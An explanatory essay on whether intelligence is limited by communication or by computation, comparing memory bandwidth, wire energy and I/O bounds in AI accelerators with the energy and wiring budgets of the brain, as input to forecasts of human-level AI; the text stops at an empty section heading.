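# Is intelligence limited by communication or by computation? Brains, AI hardware and forecasts of human-level AI

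## What does it mean for communication or computation to be the limit?

Brains and computers both communicate, moving information from where it is stored or produced to where it is used, and compute locally, transforming information that has already arrived in one place. The balance between the two matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because a common method is to estimate the brain's performance and then ask when computers will match it at an affordable price. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg with Nick Bostrom all made such estimates by counting computation. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, instead uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a machine passes messages along the links of a large network. It does so because a computer must carry information between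 the parts that do the operations, which "takes time, space and wiring".

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and they are slow. AI Impacts assumes that each sends between 0.1 and 2 pulses a second on average. But the neurons meet at 1.8–3.2×10^14 junctions, thousands for each neuron, and the junctions can all work at once. An AI chip, by contrast, does thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations a second, but all of its arithmetic units draw on the same memory through comparatively few paths.

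The figure of 10^11 neurons is rounded, but it is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude arguments. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reanalysed the two studies he could find that counted the neurons in whole human brains, nine brains in all, and concluded that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

### The parts of a brain and of a chip

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a long thin fibre called the axon. The axon reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike of its own. The strength of this effect varies between synapses, and neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

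An artificial neural network is loosely modeled on the brain. Its units hold numbers, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies any value sent along it. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The weights between two layers form a matrix (a grid of numbers), so running a signal through a layer mostly means multiplying a vector (a list of input numbers) by that matrix. Training adjusts the weights, while inference runs the trained network to get outputs without changing them.

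Most of this arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips designed with neural networks in mind, such as GPUs and TPUs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's peak speed is the maximum number of FLOPs it can do per second, written FLOP/s. The weights are stored in memory, mostly in separate stacks beside the arithmetic units, and an interconnect joins each chip to others. The connections to memory and to other chips each have a bandwidth, which is how much information they deliver per second, and a latency, which is the delay before even a very small message arrives.

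Comparisons of brains with chips easily overlook that "communication" means moving different things in each. On a chip, it is largely the fetching of stored weights, which move from memory to an arithmetic unit each time a calculation needs them. In a brain, it is mostly the delivery of spikes to synapses. The strength of a synapse stays at the synapse, so a brain has no close counterpart to fetching weights.

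### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the resource whose increase would speed up the whole system, which is not necessarily the one that uses the most energy or material. AI Impacts argues that communication is probably a bottleneck for the brain, partly because the brain devotes so much energy and tissue to it, and evolution would have put those resources elsewhere if extra communication were not valuable. But if evolution allocated the brain's resources well, a little more energy would bring the same benefit whether the brain used it for axons or for anything else. The large share devoted to communication therefore shows that communication needs a lot of energy and tissue, but not that it is scarcer than computation.

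Most real jobs also have several stages, and each may have its own bottleneck. Suppose that a program spends 80% of its time waiting for memory and 20% on arithmetic, with no overlap. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the running time to 60% of the original. Even unlimited bandwidth would leave the 20% spent on arithmetic, so the program could never run more than five times as fast. Amdahl's Law is the classic result of this kind. Under it, the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding more processors. A whole brain or a whole training run could therefore be limited by communication at some moments and by computation at others.

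### Time, energy, space and money

People who argue about the limit often have different limits in mind. A system may be limited by time, meaning that speeding up some part would let it answer sooner, or by energy, space, or the money needed to build and run it.

A recent review of AI chips shows how easily these four senses are confused. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) concludes that memory, not arithmetic, is the decisive constraint, and it has evidence in all four senses. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model writes its answer (time). An access to memory outside the chip uses hundreds of times the energy of an arithmetic operation (energy). The working notes that a model keeps about a long text can take up as much memory as the model itself (space). The International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips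 need to last through at least the end of 2027 (money). Patel and Singh take the shortage as a strong signal that memory has become the binding constraint "both economically and technically". The shortage is good evidence of an economic constraint but poor evidence of a technical one, because every accelerator needs memory to hold its weights, even one that spends all its time on arithmetic. A shortage could arise simply because manufacturers built too few memory factories.

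A system's speed and its energy use can also have different limits for physical reasons. A chip can fetch the next weights while it multiplies the previous ones, so only the slower job sets the time. But the chip uses energy for both jobs, even when they overlap. A system can therefore run at the full speed of its arithmetic while using most of its electricity to move data.

A lack of space can cause delays. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), an analysis of how large language models use accelerators, points out that high memory bandwidth helps only if the memory is large enough to hold everything the calculation needs. Otherwise the chip has to fetch the rest over a much slower link. In brains, limited space seems to restrict the wiring itself. Larger brains have more neurons but not more synapses per neuron, which *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* attributes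 to limits on volume.

### The roofline model

For time, engineers have a simple rule. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed it to help programmers find out what was holding a program back. A calculation needs a certain number of operations and has to fetch a certain number of bytes from memory. The arithmetic cannot finish sooner than the operations divided by the chip's peak speed, and the fetching cannot finish sooner than the bytes divided by the bandwidth. Even if the two overlap perfectly,

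time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ bandwidth).

Dividing the number of operations by this time gives the attainable speed, which is either the peak speed or the bandwidth times the arithmetic intensity, whichever is smaller. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations done per byte fetched from memory. In the graph that Williams and his co-authors drew of this relationship, attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof.

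The corner of the roof is the break-even point, equal to peak speed divided by bandwidth. Calculations to the left of it are memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would sit idle. Those to the right are compute-bound and would gain nothing from extra bandwidth. At the corner, neither resource is the bottleneck, as *Pagoda* (2025) observes in a study of small accelerators, so going faster takes more of both.

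The arithmetic intensity of a problem depends partly on how it is programmed. Williams and colleagues count only the bytes that come from main memory, not those supplied by the small, fast memories on the chip. A programmer can therefore raise the intensity by arranging the work to reuse data already on the chip, without changing any of the operations.

The same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another, so the claim that memory limits a model is incomplete without the name of the chip. According to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, calculations with two-byte numbers change from memory-bound to compute-bound at 139 operations per byte on NVIDIA's older V100 and at 281 on its newer B200. A calculation that does 200 operations per byte is therefore compute-bound on the V100 and memory-bound on the B200. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language-model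 inference, tries to handle such differences between GPUs.

These break-even points used to be far lower. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors of the time that had the same memory bandwidth. The later one had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed, so the break-even point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. The B200's 281 operations per byte is about sixty times higher than 4.4, partly because its figure is for two-byte numbers and the AMD figures are for eight-byte numbers. Measured per number, the break-even point rose about sixteenfold, from about 35 operations to about 560, though the B200 is a quite different kind of processor.

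The roofline is an upper bound, and a program can run well below it. The earlier AMD machine had a peak of 17.6 billion operations a second, but a program without two kinds of tuning could reach at most 2.2 billion. The model also leaves out latency, the delay between requesting data and receiving it. A memory that delivers eight trillion bytes a second still takes longer than an eighth of a trillionth of a second to return a single byte. When each step needs the result of the last, this delay can matter more than bandwidth.

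The basic version also leaves out links between chips. These can be added as a third term, the bytes sent over the interconnect divided by its bandwidth. Bandwidth falls with distance. On Google's current accelerator, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, a chip exchanges 7,380 gigabytes a second with its own memory and 1,200 with its neighbouring chips, counting both directions. Its link to the rest of the data centre carries 12.5 gigabytes a second (100 gigabits).

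### A worked example

The example chip is an imaginary accelerator that does 4×10^15 FLOP/s and has 200 GB of memory, which delivers 8×10^12 bytes a second. These round figures are close to those of real chips working on one-byte numbers. NVIDIA lists the total memory and bandwidth of a machine with eight B200 chips, and its HGX specifications give the B200's arithmetic speed and preliminary figures for its successor, Rubin. The last column is peak speed divided by bandwidth.

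| Chip | Peak speed, one-byte numbers (FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (bytes/s) | Memory | Break-even (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example chip | 4×10^15 | 8×10^12 | 200 GB | 500 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4.5×10^15 | 8×10^12 | 180 GB | about 560 |
| Google Ironwood | 4.6×10^15 | 7.4×10^12 | 206 GB | about 625 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary) | 17.5×10^15 | 22×10^12 | 288 GB | about 795 |

Suppose the example chip has to multiply a single input vector by one layer of a network, a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 one-byte weights. The matrix takes up 10^8 bytes, so the chip needs 12.5 microseconds to fetch it. For each weight, the chip does two operations: it multiplies the weight by an input number and adds the result to a running total. The 2×10^8 operations take 0.05 microseconds at peak speed. Fetching the weights therefore sets the total time, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed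 would finish no sooner. The arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte, against a break-even point of 500. The chip's utilization, the share of its peak arithmetic that does useful work, is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%.

The remedy is to process many inputs together. If the chip has a batch of 250 vectors waiting, it can fetch each weight once and use it 250 times. Fetching the weights still takes 12.5 microseconds, and the arithmetic now takes just as long. (Including the time to move the input and output numbers, at one byte each, raises the break-even batch for this matrix to about 263.) Past that point a larger batch takes proportionally longer, because arithmetic has become the bottleneck. So the same chip using the same weights can be limited by either communication or computation, depending on how much work is available at one time.

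Using smaller numbers doesn't always change the batch size at which communication and computation balance. On the B200 and Ironwood, going from two-byte to one-byte numbers doubles the arithmetic speed and halves the bytes to fetch, so everything runs twice as fast and the break-even batch size stays the same. On Rubin, however, one-byte arithmetic is more than four times as fast as two-byte arithmetic, so the break-even batch size rises from about 180 to about 400.

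Energy has its own break-even point, so *Pagoda* draws a separate roofline for it. Suppose, for illustration, that fetching a byte took as much energy as 1,000 operations. A calculation with 600 operations per byte would be compute-bound on the example chip, but moving data would still take more than 60% of the energy used for fetching and computing. Whether computation or communication limits this calculation therefore depends on whether time or energy is in short supply.

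### Why "dense connectivity" is ambiguous

One argument that communication must be the brain's limit starts from the claim that its neurons are densely connected, but whether that is true depends on what "densely" means. *Decoupling of timescales reveals sparse convergent CPG network*, a study of the spinal cord, gives the usual definition from network theory, in which density is the number of actual connections divided by the number of possible ones. A network can therefore have a great many connections and a very low density.

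Most pairs of neurons are not directly connected. Hilgetag and Goulas (2015), in *Is the brain really a small-world network?*, divide about 10^4 synapses per neuron by about 10^10 neurons and get a one-in-a-million chance that any two neurons are connected. The figure of 10^10 is roughly right for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. With 10^11 neurons and AI Impacts' lower synapse count, the chance drops to one in tens of millions. Both figures are overestimates, because a neuron can form several synapses on the same target, as *Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling* notes, and so has fewer partners than synapses.

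*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* lists the dimensions of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. A full-width layer in this artificial network takes in 7,168 numbers, and each of its 18,432 units has a weight for every one of them. Each unit has about as many inputs as a neuron, but the density of connections between the layer and its inputs is 100%. Units in layers further apart have no direct weights between them.

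Fully connected layers and brains also grow differently. Doubling both the inputs and outputs of a fully connected layer quadruples its weights and leaves its connection density at 100%. In brains, the number of synapses per neuron stays roughly constant as the number of neurons rises, so larger brains are more sparsely connected.

Even within one brain, the measured density of connections depends on the scale of the map, so people who disagree about whether the brain is densely or very sparsely wired may be describing the same tissue. More than 60% of the possible links between areas of the macaque cortex exist, according to data that Hilgetag and Goulas review. They also cite a human brain-imaging dataset that has a density of 26% when researchers divide the brain into large regions and 3% when they divide it into small ones.

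Distance matters as well, since a short connection uses less wire. *Criteria on Balance, Stability, and Excitability in Cortical Networks* collects experiments on cortical neurons about 150 micrometres apart. About 10–20% of pairs are connected when both cells are excitatory, and about 40–60% when at least one is inhibitory. Connections are also concentrated among neighbours in the complete wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly brain. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed its 127,978 neurons, counting two as connected only if they shared at least five synapses. The chance of a connection between any two was 0.000161, and the average neuron had about 20 incoming and 20 outgoing connections. Over 71% of connections joined neurons within 50 micrometres of each other, though fewer than 3% of all pairs were that close. Despite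 this sparse wiring, a signal could get from almost any neuron to almost any other in an average of between four and five steps.

Connection density is also a weaker guide to the bottleneck than it seems. Quadrupling the weights in a layer quadruples both the bytes to fetch and the operations to do, so the arithmetic intensity for one input vector stays at 2 operations per byte. Removing most of the connections does not raise the ratio either. A full matrix of eight-byte numbers allows 0.25 operations per byte when it multiplies a single vector, and Williams and colleagues put the figure for a sparse matrix at 0.17 to 0.25. The sparse matrix requires less total work, but the computer must also fetch a record of where each remaining connection leads. A brain needs no such record because each axon physically runs to its target, but this wiring takes up volume.

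## Why does moving information cost so much?

Wires take up space on a chip, as axons do in a brain, and sending a signal along a wire uses energy. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge the whole length of the wire, so sending it ten times as far takes about ten times the energy. A circuit that adds two numbers is only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, but the numbers may come from the other side of the chip or from a memory chip centimetres away. Most of the energy used to fetch them goes into moving them that distance.

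### Energy per operation and energy per fetch

Estimates of how much more energy a fetch takes than an operation range from about 15 times to about 64,000 times. The largest appears in Wu, Zhao and colleagues' *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026). They report that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching the two numbers from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules. (A nanojoule is 1,000 picojoules, and a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules.)

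Wu and colleagues took these figures from the computer architect William Dally's half of a published debate, Dally and Vishkin's *On the Model of Computation* (2022). Dally argues that the standard theoretical models of computing mislead programmers because they count an addition and a fetch from anywhere in memory as the same amount of work. He doesn't say which generation of chips his figures describe. A 32-bit addition took about 63 femtojoules on 28-nanometre chips, which date from around 2011, so his figure of 20 femtojoules probably describes a much newer chip.

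| Operation | Energy of the operation | Energy of the fetch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit addition (Dally) | 0.02 pJ | 1,300 pJ for two 32-bit numbers | about 64,000 |
| Multiply-and-add (Dally) | 0.16 pJ | 320 pJ for one 16-bit number | 2,000 |
| Floating-point operation, 45-nanometre class (Patel and Singh) | a few pJ | 1,300–2,600 pJ for 64 bits | hundreds to about 1,000 |
| Addition instruction on an ordinary processor (Dally) | 80 pJ | 1,200 pJ | 15 |

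Patel and Singh's figures are for chips from around 2008. Fetching two 32-bit numbers, or 64 bits, takes about as much energy in their account as in Dally's, but the ratio of that energy to the energy of an arithmetic operation differs by a factor of sixty or more. Part of the difference comes from progress in transistors and part from the choice of operation. Adding whole numbers takes about the least energy of anything a processor does, while neural networks spend most of their time multiplying.

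The multiply-and-add is the better guide to AI chips, but its ratio of 2,000 depends on the kind of memory. Dally's figures amount to about 20 picojoules a bit, and some low-power memory uses only about 4, which would lower the ratio to 400. Applying the figure of 64,000 to neural networks therefore probably overstates the gap by a factor of thirty or more.

The ratio is only 15 because an ordinary processor spends most of its energy fetching, interpreting and scheduling instructions, and very little on the addition itself. Accelerators remove most of that overhead, so fetching data makes up much more of the total, even though it takes no more energy than on an ordinary processor.

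### Why smaller transistors don't solve the problem

Moving two 32-bit numbers one millimetre takes 1.9 picojoules by Dally's figures, nearly a hundred times the energy needed to add them. At that rate, moving them more than about a hundredth of a millimetre takes more energy than adding them.

Smaller transistors hold less charge, so each generation of chips does arithmetic with less energy. Wires have not improved in the same way, because the charge a millimetre of wire holds depends mainly on the proportions of the wire and the gap beside it. Shrinking both together leaves the energy per millimetre roughly the same. A circuit copied onto a newer process does get shorter wires, but designers have generally used the extra room for more arithmetic units and more memory, so chips have stayed about as wide and signals still have to cross them.

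Dive into Deep Learning's *Hardware* chapter adds that data often have to move from one chip to another, and that the wires between chips have shrunk more slowly than the transistors inside the chips. According to Dally, sending 64 bits off a chip takes 320 picojoules, about four times the energy needed to send them from one corner of a large chip to the other.

### Does the cost grow with the square of the distance?

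In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) makes the stronger claim that "movement scales quadratically with distance to local computation units", and uses it to argue that AI hardware will soon stop improving. If he were right, moving data twice as far would take four times the resources.

The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. The wire's resistance slows the flow of charge, and its capacitance determines how much charge has to flow before the signal registers at the far end. The delay is roughly the product of resistance and capacitance, which are both proportional to length.

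Chip designers avoid this by breaking long wires up with repeaters, small amplifiers that receive the signal and resend it. If a designer cuts a wire into ten equal pieces, each piece has a hundredth of the original delay, so the ten together have a tenth of it, plus the repeaters' own delay. A wire twice as long needs twice as many pieces of the same length, so the total delay is proportional to distance, not to its square. The energy per bit is roughly proportional to distance with or without repeaters, though the repeaters use some energy.

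Dally's figures fit this. Moving 64 bits one millimetre takes 1.9 picojoules and 0.4 nanoseconds. Moving them 40 millimetres, from corner to corner of a chip 20 millimetres on a side, takes 77 picojoules and 16 nanoseconds. Distance, energy and delay all rise about fortyfold. Engineers sometimes judge a design by its energy multiplied by its delay, and that product grows with the square of distance because energy and delay each grow in proportion to distance.

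Distance still matters a great deal when delay grows linearly with it. Signals on a chip are slow because the wires are thin and resistive, not because of the speed of light. A signal takes 16 nanoseconds to cross the chip, and in that time a signal on a good off-chip link would travel more than two and a half metres.

To support his claim, Dettmers points to caches, the small, fast memories close to a processor's arithmetic units. He notes that the three usual levels of cache use the same technology, but that the larger ones are slower because they are farther away. This is good evidence that delay increases with distance, but it doesn't show that delay increases with the square of the distance.

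### Why larger memories are slower

There is a quantity that does grow with the square of distance, and it is the amount of memory within reach. On a flat chip, the area within a distance r of an arithmetic unit is proportional to r². If memory fills that area evenly, the amount of memory M is proportional to r² too, so

distance to the farthest memory ∝ √M.

If delay is proportional to distance, a memory four times as large takes about twice as long to answer.

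In Dally's example, wires account for nearly all the time and energy needed to read from a large memory. Reading 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte block of memory takes 0.64 picojoules and 0.3 nanoseconds. A 256-megabyte memory made of such blocks covers about 100 square millimetres, and reading 64 bits from it takes 58 picojoules and 12.3 nanoseconds. The block that holds the data is no slower, and the extra time and energy are used to send the request about 15 millimetres and bring the data back. By the square-root rule, a one-gigabyte memory built the same way would take about 24 nanoseconds.

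Stacking memory in three dimensions helps, because the volume within a distance r grows as r³, so it takes eight times the memory to double the distance. But heat makes dense stacks hard to run at high speed. *Memory Caches*, a University of Illinois course text, explains that faster memory uses more power, and that engineers can remove the resulting heat from a small area but not easily from a large one. Fast memory also costs more. Computers therefore have a series of memories, from small, fast ones beside the arithmetic units to large, slow ones farther away.

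### Why links grow more slowly than arithmetic

Geometry also limits bandwidth. Suppose arithmetic units are spread evenly over a square region of a chip, and all data enter through wires across its edge. Doubling the side of the square quadruples the number of units but only doubles the length of the edge, so each unit has half as many wires to supply it. To keep every unit busy, the chip has to use each incoming number in twice as many operations.

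A cube has the same problem in a milder form. Doubling its side gives eight times the volume but only four times the surface. For N units, the room for links grows as N^(1/2) on a flat chip and as N^(2/3) in a solid block. Manufacturers can put memory on top of a chip so that data enter through its whole face instead of its edge. This adds a lot of bandwidth, but the stack is now a solid block, so further growth is subject to the N^(2/3) limit.

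How many links a system needs is a separate matter, which depends on its design. Engineers describe this need with Rent's rule, a regularity that they have observed in circuits. *line loss for intelligence*, a blog essay, states it as

E ∝ N^p,

where N is the number of elements in a part of the system and E is the number of connections between that part and everything else. The exponent p measures how local the wiring is. If the elements form a flat grid and connect only to their neighbours, p is 1/2, because only the elements at the edge of a part have outside connections. If they connect to partners at random across a large system, p is close to 1, because nearly every connection from a small part leads outside it.

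If p is 0.75, a part with 16 times as many elements needs 8 times as many outside connections. On a flat chip, its edge is only 4 times as long, and in a solid block, its surface is only about 6.3 times as large. The designer must pack the wires more tightly or accept that some elements will wait for data. The essay cites work by Bassett and colleagues that found Rent's rule in human brain networks as well as in circuits. But the rule only describes how people and evolution have built things, so a designer who finds a more local arrangement can lower p.

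### The least traffic that a calculation needs

On a machine with a small fast memory and a large slow one, some calculations require moving fewer numbers between the two than others, but there is a mathematical limit to how few. *I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) gives a way to calculate that limit.

Their method is a game with pebbles, played on a diagram that has a point for every input and every intermediate result. A red pebble on a point means its value is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player starts with blue pebbles on the inputs and has to finish with blue pebbles on the outputs, but has only M red pebbles, one for each number that fits in fast memory. The player may compute a value, putting a red pebble on it, only if all its inputs already have red pebbles. In the scoring given in course notes from ENS Lyon (2020), computing a value adds nothing,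 while each read into fast memory or write to slow memory adds one to the score. The lowest possible score is the least traffic that any program could achieve for that diagram.

For multiplying two n×n matrices in the ordinary way, Hong and Kung proved that this minimum is on the order of

n³ ÷ √M numbers.

"In the ordinary way" means with all n³ multiplications. The result does not cover cleverer methods that do fewer of them.

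The square root has a geometric explanation, similar to the argument about surfaces and volumes. Each multiplication combines one number from the first matrix with one from the second, and adds the product to one number in the result. We can picture the n³ multiplications as small cubes stacked into a large one. A block b cubes on a side contains b³ multiplications, but it needs only b² numbers from each input matrix and contributes to only b² results, so the work grows with the block's volume and the traffic with the area of its faces. Fast memory has room for faces of about M numbers, so b can be about √M, and the machine can use each number it fetches in about √M multiplications. A theorem about the shadows of solid shapes shows that no other way of grouping the multiplications does better by more than a constant factor.

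Programs can move almost as little data as the bound allows. Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) derived an exact version of the bound and an order of operations that, with a fast memory of 10 megabytes, moves at most 0.03% more data than that minimum.

### A small example

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because the result has 16 numbers and each is the sum of four products. A simple program computes these numbers one at a time. For each one, it reads a row of four numbers from the first matrix and a column of four from the second, which makes 128 reads in total.

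A better program works on a tile, a 2×2 block of results, and keeps the four running sums in fast memory. At each step it reads two numbers from the first matrix and two from the second. It multiplies each number from the first matrix by both numbers from the second, so four reads supply four multiplications. The tile is finished after four steps and 16 reads. The four tiles together take 64 reads, half as many as before, for the same 64 multiplications.

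If the tiles are b numbers on a side, the program reads 2n³/b numbers and needs fast memory for little more than b² running sums. With b at about √M, it reads about 2n³/√M numbers, in line with the bound.

The savings are larger for large matrices. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices of one-byte numbers takes the example chip 2×10^12 operations, or 0.5 milliseconds at peak speed. The table shows how long the chip needs to fetch the inputs, assuming each running sum takes four bytes.

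| Side of tile | Fast memory for running sums | Bytes fetched | Time to fetch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bytes | 2×10^12 | 250 ms |
| 10 | 400 bytes | 2×10^11 | 25 ms |
| 100 | 40 kilobytes | 2×10^10 | 2.5 ms |
| 500 | 1 megabyte | 4×10^9 | 0.5 ms |
| 1,000 | 4 megabytes | 2×10^9 | 0.25 ms |

Without tiles, the chip would spend 500 times as long fetching data as doing arithmetic. With one megabyte of fast memory, the two take equally long, which is the corner of the chip's roofline. With four megabytes, arithmetic is the bottleneck.

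### What the bound means for faster chips

The amount of data a chip has to move therefore depends on the program as well as the wires. Dally gives the example of adding up a long table of numbers spread over 16 chips. If each processor adds the numbers stored beside it and passes on only its total, the job takes a few hundred times less energy than if the processors fetch numbers from random places, even though the number of additions is the same.

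Recalculating a result sometimes takes less energy than storing it and reading it back. Training a neural network uses each layer's outputs twice, some time apart. By Dally's figures, writing one 16-bit output to memory outside the chip and reading it back takes 640 picojoules. In a layer of 256 units, recalculating it takes 256 multiply-and-adds, or about 41 picojoules. Recalculating uses less energy for layers of up to about 4,000 units. This assumes that the weights are already on the chip, because fetching 256 weights from outside would take far more energy than recalculating saves.

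A designer can also reduce communication by changing the network itself. Wu and colleagues rebuilt ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, out of units with several branches, loosely modeled on the branches through which neurons receive signals. Each branch processes its inputs separately, and the unit passes on only the sum of the results. They kept the number of weights and operations the same. Networks with as few as a quarter of the original units in each layer still recognized images about as well, and only a quarter as many numbers passed between layers.

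Fast memory helps less when a calculation reuses little of its data. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic ten times as fast but has the same memory bandwidth. To stay busy with matrix multiplication, it must use each number it fetches in ten times as many operations. Because this reuse grows only with the square root of the fast memory's size, the chip needs 100 times as much fast memory, which extends ten times as far across a flat chip.

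A larger memory helps much less with the fast Fourier transform, a method of splitting a signal into its frequencies. Hong and Kung showed that its minimum traffic is inversely proportional to the logarithm of M. Increasing the fast memory from a thousand numbers to a million cuts the minimum traffic of matrix multiplication about 32-fold, but only halves that of a large Fourier transform.

Multiplying a matrix by a single vector, as in the earlier worked example, is worse still because each weight is used only once. A larger fast memory therefore saves almost nothing unless it already holds much of the matrix. Lecture notes from MIT give about n²/M transfers for this case, but that figure cannot include reading the matrix, which has n² numbers.

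*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) compared designs for arithmetic units and memories, and concluded that memory accesses set a minimum energy per operation, however efficient the arithmetic becomes. A chip can get well below the usual minimum only if it rarely accesses most of its memory, which requires programs that do nearly all their work on data stored nearby.

By Dally's figures, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 320 picojoules and using it once takes 0.16. Arithmetic that took no energy would therefore save 0.05% of the total in a program that uses each weight once, and half in a program that uses each weight 2,000 times per fetch.

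## What limits the brain, its wiring or its cells?

A brain stores the strength of each connection at the synapse, so it avoids the memory fetches that use so much of an AI chip's energy. It still has to send spikes along its axons, and by one estimate this takes far more energy than all the computing its neurons do. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, reached that estimate by classifying the brain's energy use according to its role in processing information rather than the part of the cell that uses it.

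In the commentary *Brain power*, Balasubramanian (2021) gives the optic nerve as an example of communication, because it carries visual information from the eye to the brain unchanged. In Levy and Calvert's account of computation, each neuron uses its inputs to estimate or predict a hidden quantity and encodes the result in the time between its spikes.

They start from a formula for how many bits of information this computation yields per joule. That yield depends on the number of a neuron's input synapses multiplied by the fraction that transmit successfully. It peaks when the product is about 2,000, close to the value they derive from data on cortical neurons.

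To use the formula, Levy and Calvert had to know how much energy goes to each function, so they estimated how the brain's power is divided. The brain takes in about 20 watts of glucose, but its cells run on ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy inside them, and some of the glucose's energy is lost in making it. An early version of the work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put cortical computation at 0.2 watts of ATP and long-distance communication at more than 20 times that, or over 4 watts. The version from a year later put the ratio at 35.

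### Where the energy goes

Neurons spend most of their signalling energy pumping ions (charged atoms) across their membranes. A neuron at rest keeps a voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential, by holding more sodium outside than inside. Sodium constantly leaks in, so the pumps never stop. A spike lets in more sodium as it travels. When it reaches a synapse, the synapse releases a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the receiving neuron, and sodium enters there too. These postsynaptic currents arise mostly in the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs.

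*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much energy each process uses in rodents. Grey matter holds the cell bodies, dendrites and most of the synapses, while white matter consists mainly of long axons. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) adapted their analysis to the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex and has larger neurons. The table splits Lennie's 13% for spikes and the currents they cause according to his breakdown of a single spike. The last column gives Levy and Calvert's classification, as *Brain power* describes it.

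| Process | Rodent grey matter, share of signalling energy (Attwell and Laughlin) | Human neocortex, share of all energy (Lennie) | Levy and Calvert count it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 13% | 38% (28% neurons, 10% supporting cells) | communication, where it is in axons |
| Spikes | 47% | about 6% | communication |
| Postsynaptic currents | 34% | about 7% | computation |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 3% (recycling only) | under 2% | communication |
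| Upkeep unrelated to signalling | not included | about 48% | neither |

The two budgets differ so much partly because Lennie's percentages include upkeep and partly because he concluded that human neurons fire rarely. The rodent budget also probably overstates the share of energy used by spikes. *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) revised the older figures after experiments showed that spikes in mammals use less energy than had been assumed.

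Total energy use seems to rise in proportion to the number of synapses. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014), the human and macaque cortex typically use about 7,000 glucose molecules a second per synapse, and the figure for a given region stays roughly constant from birth to adulthood. Lennie's numbers work out to about 5,700. But a synapse both receives a message and begins the receiving neuron's processing of it, so we can't infer from this pattern whether communication or computation uses more energy.

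### How the ratio depends on definitions

Lennie's breakdown of the energy used by a single spike shows that the split between communication and computation depends heavily on whether the currents in receiving neurons count as computation. Those currents take 52% of the energy, the trip along the axon 33%, transmitter release and recycling 9%, and the spread of the spike through the sending neuron's own dendrites and cell body about 6%. If the currents are computation, as Levy and Calvert hold, communication uses 42% of the energy and computation 58%. If they are the last step in delivering the message, communication uses 94% and computation about 6%.

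Levy and Calvert's classification explains only part of their ratio of 35 between the energy used for communication and for computation. They also count the energy that maintains the resting potentials of axons as communication. In Lennie's account, the average neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and 10 millimetres of dendrite. The dendrites are three times as thick, so the axon has about three-quarters of the membrane. If sodium leaks in evenly across the membrane, keeping axons at rest takes about 21% of the cortex's energy. Adding the spikes in axons and the handling of transmitter brings communication to about 27%, against 7% for postsynaptic currents, a ratio of about four. The rest of the gap must come from different estimates of the individual items and from the long axons of the white matter, which Lennie left out.

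Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier arrived at a much higher ratio, about 50,000 to one, by attributing 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication. They had noticed that a neuron uses more than 10^8 times the minimum energy that physics allows for its information processing. They classified nearly all of that energy as communication within the neuron and predicted that the remaining form of computation would run close to the physical minimum.

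Levy and Calvert also arrived at the later definition of neural computation by looking for one under which the brain is optimal, then checked it against their audit. The definition has a sensible basis in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures* (Levy and Baxter, 2002), which treats a neuron's information processing as adding up inputs in the dendrites and cell body. But someone who thinks that the synapses or the axon also transform information would define computation differently and get a different ratio from the same cells.

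AI Impacts also used Lennie's budget, but could show only that communication takes at least 10% of the brain's energy. Spikes and resting potentials take about 40% of the total, and axons use about 30% of a spike's energy. AI Impacts suspected that axons account for an even larger share of the resting potentials, so it took 30% of 40%, or 12%, as a rough minimum. Without that assumption, only the spikes in axons can be counted with confidence, and they use about 5% of the cortex's energy. The membrane calculation supports the assumption and suggests a figure closer to a quarter for the cortex. That figure may not hold for the rest of the brain, since the neocortex uses only 44% of the brain's energy.

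### Wiring takes up space

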